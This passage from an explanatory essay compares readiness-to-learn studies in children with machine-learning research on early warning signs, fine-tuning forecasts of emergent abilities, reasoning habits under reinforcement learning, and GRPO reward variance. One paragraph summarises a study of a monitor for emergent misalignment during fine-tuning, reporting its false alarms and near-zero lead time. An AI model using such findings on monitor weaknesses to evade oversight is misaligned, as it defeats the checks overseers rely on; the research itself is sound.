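Howe's other experiments show that a promising sign can do badly on harder cases. In 466 grokking runs on arithmetic and image tasks, one measure of internal activity had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On fresh runs it produced false alarms, and it turned out to be largely detecting Howe's changes to the training method. For the arithmetic networks, no method kept false alarms to 5%, because networks that could not generalize showed more apparent progress than those that were about to. This is a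 good reason to be cautious about the signals that Xu and Truong's team propose, which have not been tested this way.

Reducing false alarms can also make a sign fragile. On the image task, Howe's best forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the delay before grokking. It avoided false alarms by relying on details of the training conditions, and its warning time collapsed when Howe changed those conditions. A simpler measure still gave thousands of steps of warning but was more prone to false alarms.

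### How far the likeness to mismatch goes

The clearest parallel with children comes from OLMo-2, a public language model that Howe tested at several checkpoints. After one billion tokens of training, its previous-token score was 0.22, more than twice the threshold, but its copying advantage was −0.14 nats, so repetition gave it no benefit. By the next checkpoint Howe reports, at 21 billion tokens, the model could copy. A child who pairs the checkers with her hands while saying that one row has more is in a similar position to the model at one billion tokens, since she already has part of what she needs but her spoken answer doesn't yet reflect it.

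The likeness is limited. The previous-token head is a known part of the mechanism that later does the copying, so researchers had good reason to expect it to form first. But nobody has shown that a gestured strategy is a necessary part of a later spoken one, and most of the children in Alibali's study who voiced a correct strategy for the first time had not gestured it beforehand.

The network also has only one channel of expression, its predictions. A teacher can see a child's hands, but the head is visible only to someone who examines the network's internal activity and knows what to look for. The child's gesture can also convey a complete strategy that competes with the one in her speech, whereas the head cannot continue a sequence by itself and doesn't favour a rival answer. Howe's result is therefore good evidence that a component can predict an ability that depends on it, but not that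 inconsistency predicts change.

A closer parallel to the false alarms is that children may point to numbers only to show where the numbers are. The head in Howe's second language likewise formed because it was useful for something else. In both cases, an observer needs more evidence to tell what the behaviour or component is for.

### What a warning sign must report

A useful report on a warning sign gives its lead time in individual runs, including the runs in which it came late or not at all. It also gives the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the change that still set off the alarm. Finally, it tests the sign on fresh runs after fixing the threshold and the forecast. By this standard, the evidence is uneven:

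| Sign | What it measures | Lead time | False alarms | Test on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | Variability of the loss | Not reported | Rate not reported | None reported |
| Order of updates (Xu) | Sensitivity of training | 200 to 112,000 steps | Rate not reported | Same alarm rule on new tasks, but no fixed forecast of timing |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | Progress | 1,020 steps on average for the sharp drop | At least one, in a different type of network | Forecast tested on runs left out of the fit |
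| Previous-token head (Howe) | Progress | Median 975 steps | 0 of 10 in one language, 10 of 10 in another | Yes, with the rule fixed in advance |
| Head and early copying together (Howe) | Progress | Median 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 in the harder language | Sign fixed before the runs |

A monitor can have a low false-alarm rate and still give little advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for harmful behaviour that develops while a language model receives further training. It wrongly flagged only 2% of safe checkpoints, but its median lead time was zero. Of the 24 alarms with a measurable lead time, 4 came before the change, 16 at the same checkpoint, and 4 after it. All five wrongly flagged checkpoints were in runs that later became harmful, so someone counting whole runs would call them early warnings.

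The reliability of a sign also depends on how common the change is. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of runs that will change and 10% of runs that won't. If half of all runs change, 89% of the runs that show the sign will change. If only one run in ten changes, that figure drops to 47%.

Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence for early warnings from inside networks is retrospective. Researchers usually study a finished mechanism and then look for traces of it in saved checkpoints. Howe's tests on fresh runs are an exception, but they cover only small networks and one ability whose precursor was already known. For most abilities, researchers don't yet know which component to watch.

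The child studies meet this standard only in part. Mismatch has no natural lead time, because the experimenter decides when the lesson takes place. The false-alarm rates, calculated from the published counts, were 22% in the 1988 equivalence study (5 of the 23 children who didn't learn were discordant) and 21% in the balance-beam study (8 of the 39 who didn't improve). The sign also missed many learners, identifying only 8 of 14 in the equivalence study and 28 of 60 in the balance-beam study. Later researchers often changed the threshold or the way they counted explanations without gesture, so they were not testing a fixed rule. Alibali's study tested the general idea again with the same type of problem, and mismatches did not predict learning.

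## Training tests: which networks gain most from the same lesson?

A researcher can copy a network checkpoint and give each copy a different lesson, knowing that all the copies started in exactly the same state, which is impossible with children. She can also give the same lesson to several checkpoints that perform equally badly and see which gains most. This is the pretest, lesson and posttest design of the child studies, with far fewer unknown differences between the learners.

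### One rule, two ages

Siegler's 1976 balance-scale study is a good model for such tests. His 5- and 8-year-olds both judged by weight alone, but the older children gained more from feedback. According to McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, this difference appeared with only one of two lessons. In both, children predicted which side would go down and then saw what happened. Some children saw distance problems, with equal weights at different distances. Others saw conflict problems, with more weight on one side but the weight farther out on the other.

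Most 5-year-olds and 8-year-olds learned from the distance problems and began to use distance when the weights were equal. Most 8-year-olds learned at least that much from the conflict problems too. The 5-year-olds who saw conflict problems either kept judging by weight or became inconsistent. Their inconsistency followed a lesson they had failed to learn from, so an observer would have been wrong to take it as a sign of readiness.

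The younger children seem to have learned less from conflict problems because they had taken in only the weights. After training in how to represent distance, they could learn from these problems much as the 8-year-olds did. Age alone can't explain the original difference, because the same children learned more after the training.

### Learning that the answers don't show

James McClelland built a small neural network to model these results. It receives the number of weights on each side, from 1 to 5, and their distance from the centre, also from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible problems. Between the input and output are four hidden units, two that process weight and two that process distance. Two output units stand for "left side down" and "right side down". If their activity differs by less than about a third, the answer counts as "balance".

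McClelland assumed that children see more cases where weight matters than where distance does. Each problem with equal distances therefore appeared 5 or 10 times as often as each other problem, so these problems made up 56% or 71% of the training list. After every 100 training problems, McClelland tested the network on 24 items based on one of Siegler's tests. At first its answer to every item was "balance", and then its answers settled into a pattern based on weight alone.

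McClelland and Jenkins gave the conflict lesson to the network at two points in this weight-only phase. When the lesson came after 20 rounds of training, the network's performance gradually fell to chance. When it came after 40 rounds, the network started using distance when the weights were equal after a single pass through the same problems. The network had followed the same rule at both points, but by round 40 its connections for distance had begun to organise, though they were still too weak to change an answer.

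A toy version with two connections shows how this can happen. Distance affects the answer through a connection of strength a into a hidden unit and a connection of strength b out of it, so its total effect is ab, which should be 1. Each update adds 0.1 × (1 − ab) × b to a, and 0.1 × (1 − ab) × a to b, so each connection changes slowly while the other is weak. The answer stays at "balance" while the total effect is below 0.33.

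| Strength of each connection | Effect of distance before the lesson | Effect after three updates | Answer after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | Balance |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | The side with the greater distance |

Both toy networks fail the pretest in the same way and receive the same lesson, yet only one passes the posttest. Before the lesson, each would give the same wrong answer every time, so readiness can grow without visible variability.

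McClelland's full network was inconsistent on distance problems only during its brief switch to using distance. Its answers to conflict problems later became variable too, and generally stayed that way for the rest of training. It never fully mastered the correct rule, multiplying weight by distance, so its variability was not followed by a further change.

The scoring may have hidden some earlier inconsistency. Siegler's criteria require only 83% of answers to fit a rule, so a network could break the rule on 4 of the 24 items and still count as following it. A short test can also make a learner look more erratic than she is. McClelland and Jenkins cite a 1985 study by Ferretti and colleagues of children whose answers to conflict problems had looked like guesses. Testing with more problems showed that the children were trading weight off against distance.

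Jenkins then reproduced Siegler's lessons more closely. He gave a network that had learned only about weight two lessons of 640 trials, one on distance problems and one on conflict problems, and reset it between them. It learned from the distance lesson but not from the conflict lesson. He next trained it to report which side had the greater distance. This changed only the distance part of the network and did not alter its predictions. After that, the network learned from the same conflict lesson. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 50% on two types of conflict problem and fell from 100% to 75% on the type in which the heavier side goes down.

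Some of these results depended on the modellers' choices. The failed conflict lesson destroyed the weight-only rule in the earlier version but left it intact in Jenkins's version. Jenkins had set the connections for weight to learn slowly or not at all, to represent knowledge that was already stable. McClelland had also built separate pathways for weight and distance, and the stages are much less clear without them. Thomas (2009) later varied the settings, problem encoding and training environment in similar networks to find out what makes development vary across groups and within individuals.

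The model shows that hidden learning could explain Siegler's result, but not that it does. It also makes Brainerd's objection harder to state, because readiness to learn in this model is knowledge too weak to affect an answer. The network knew more about distance at round 40 than at round 20, so it had a head start, even though no test of its answers would have found one.

### How much teaching a model needs

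The same idea works on language models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that performed at about chance on a task and asked how much stronger a model would have to be to succeed. Their lesson was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. They gave the posttest to the fine-tuned models, but wanted to predict how well models would do with only a few examples in the prompt.

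Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples made it appear in weaker models still. To describe this, they used each model's pretraining loss L, its error in predicting ordinary text, as a measure of its general strength. Performance stays at a floor B until the loss falls below a threshold E, and then rises in a straight line:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

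E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fitted A, B, k, α and C to many fine-tuned checkpoints, then set D to the number of examples in the prompt to estimate the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning. With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.8, the threshold is a loss of 2.15 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 2.03 after 100, and 1.88 with only five examples in the prompt. A model with a loss of 2.1 would then succeed after 1,000 examples but not after 100, while a model with a loss of 2.0 would need no more than 100. Both would fail the pretest, but the number of fine-tuning examples each needs shows how close it is to succeeding without fine-tuning.

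Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked its forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They then left out the smaller model's later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed.

| Task | How much more computation the first successful model had needed |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
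| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss, which is a looser standard than it sounds. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to a hard programming test that every LLaMA 2 model failed, they put the threshold 0.15 below the loss of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. By their conversion, reaching that threshold would take a model with about 325 billion parameters. They could not check the forecast because Meta had trained no such model. On the school mathematics problems, one forecast failed even though an earlier one, made from weaker checkpoints, had succeeded.

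These models are weak by today's standards, but the experiment still helps to separate general readiness from readiness for a particular concept. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss gained about equally from fine-tuning, so general strength accounted for most of the difference in which models benefited, much as age or mathematical ability might among children. Researchers looking for a sign of readiness for a particular concept would need models with equal loss that gain unequally.

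The method finds how near a model is to an ability by trying to teach it, without relying on variability. Teachers usually find Vygotsky's zone of proximal development the same way. Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that more pretraining would have produced anyway, or reveal an ability the model already has. Models also learn shortcuts from fine-tuning, such as favouring the most common answer, so Snell and colleagues added a term to the formula to allow for this.

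### Two models that gained unequally

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning as the lesson in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. In this method, a model attempts problems, is rewarded for each correct answer, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that earned rewards. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

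Two models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of problems and Llama about 30%. To explain the gap, the researchers examined how the models had reasoned before training. Qwen had more often checked its results, abandoned approaches that weren't working, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target.

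Two models from different companies differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that those habits caused the gain. To test whether they did, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned copies of Llama, the weaker model, on sample solutions that displayed the habits, then gave the copies the same reinforcement learning.

| What Llama saw first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
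| Solutions with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length | About 30–35% |
| Solutions showing all four habits | As good as Qwen or better |
| The same habits, but only in solutions with wrong answers | The same as with correct solutions |

The filler solutions rule out longer answers as the explanation for Llama's improvement, and the wrong solutions rule out exposure to correct ones. This kind of evidence has been hard to get in the gesture studies. It was possible here because the experimenters induced the behaviour themselves and could hold correctness constant.

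The wrong solutions still gave the primed copies a head start by teaching them a useful method. In a game with a limited number of combinations, a player who checks each result and tries again will often reach the target eventually. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that such habits may be necessary for a model to make good use of longer reasoning. Llama improved somewhat without them, so they were not necessary for every gain.

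To test whether the examples had to come from the game, the researchers also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages, chosen because they contained the four habits. Llama then gained about as much as Qwen. In a strong control, a copy trained on the same amount of mathematics with few of these habits gained little.

Of the four habits, abandoning an approach is the closest to strategy variability, because a model that does so uses at least two approaches to one problem. But the researchers counted habits, not the number of strategies a model used, so their results don't rule out that a model that switched at random without checking its work would gain nothing. During reinforcement learning, the copies that had seen all four habits checked their work and abandoned failed approaches more often, but set intermediate goals and worked backwards less often.

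### When every attempt earns the same reward

Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviours that appear in successful attempts. The need for variation is explicit in a simpler method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became prominent with the 2025 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In GRPO, a model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

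Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and each earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Variance of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
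| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO normally also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58. This makes the influence of mixed groups more similar, but groups with identical rewards still contribute nothing.

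Before the division, the variance also gives the average strength of the learning signal. Suppose a single adjustable number θ sets the success rate, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A small increase in θ raises the log-probability of a success at a rate of 1 − p and changes that of a failure at a rate of −p. With a large group, the advantages are also 1 − p and −p. Multiplying each rate by its advantage, and weighting by how often successes and failures occur, gives:

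average push on θ = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is exactly the variance of the rewards, so the push is strongest when the model succeeds half the time.

Small groups waste many attempts on problems far from the middle. All eight attempts have the same result with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that all eight attempts earn the same reward |
|---|---|---|
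| 0.01 | 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |

This suggests choosing problems that the model solves some of the time. A fair test would train two copies of one checkpoint with the same total number of attempts, one on problems with intermediate success rates and the other on a random selection, then test both on new problems. The total should include the attempts used to estimate success rates, which change as the model learns. Eight failures also don't justify discarding a problem permanently, because a model that solves it 1% of the time has about a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

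With right-or-wrong rewards, the success rate p determines both difficulty and variation, so the two can't be separated. With partial credit, two problems can have the same average reward but different variation. If every attempt at one problem earns 0.5, while attempts at the other earn 0 or 1 equally often, the model learns only from the second.

Variation plays a stronger role here than in the child studies. A mismatch may be only a symptom of a child's readiness, whereas differences in reward provide the learning signal in this kind of training, which can't work without them. Only learning from one's own successes and failures requires this variation. McClelland's network and the fine-tuned models were trained on correct answers, so they could learn from problems they always got wrong.

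The rewards also have to vary. A model that tries eight different wrong strategies gets zero reward each time and learns nothing, while a model that applies one strategy unreliably can get a useful mix of rewards. Most of the children in Alibali's study were like the first model, because all their strategies were wrong.
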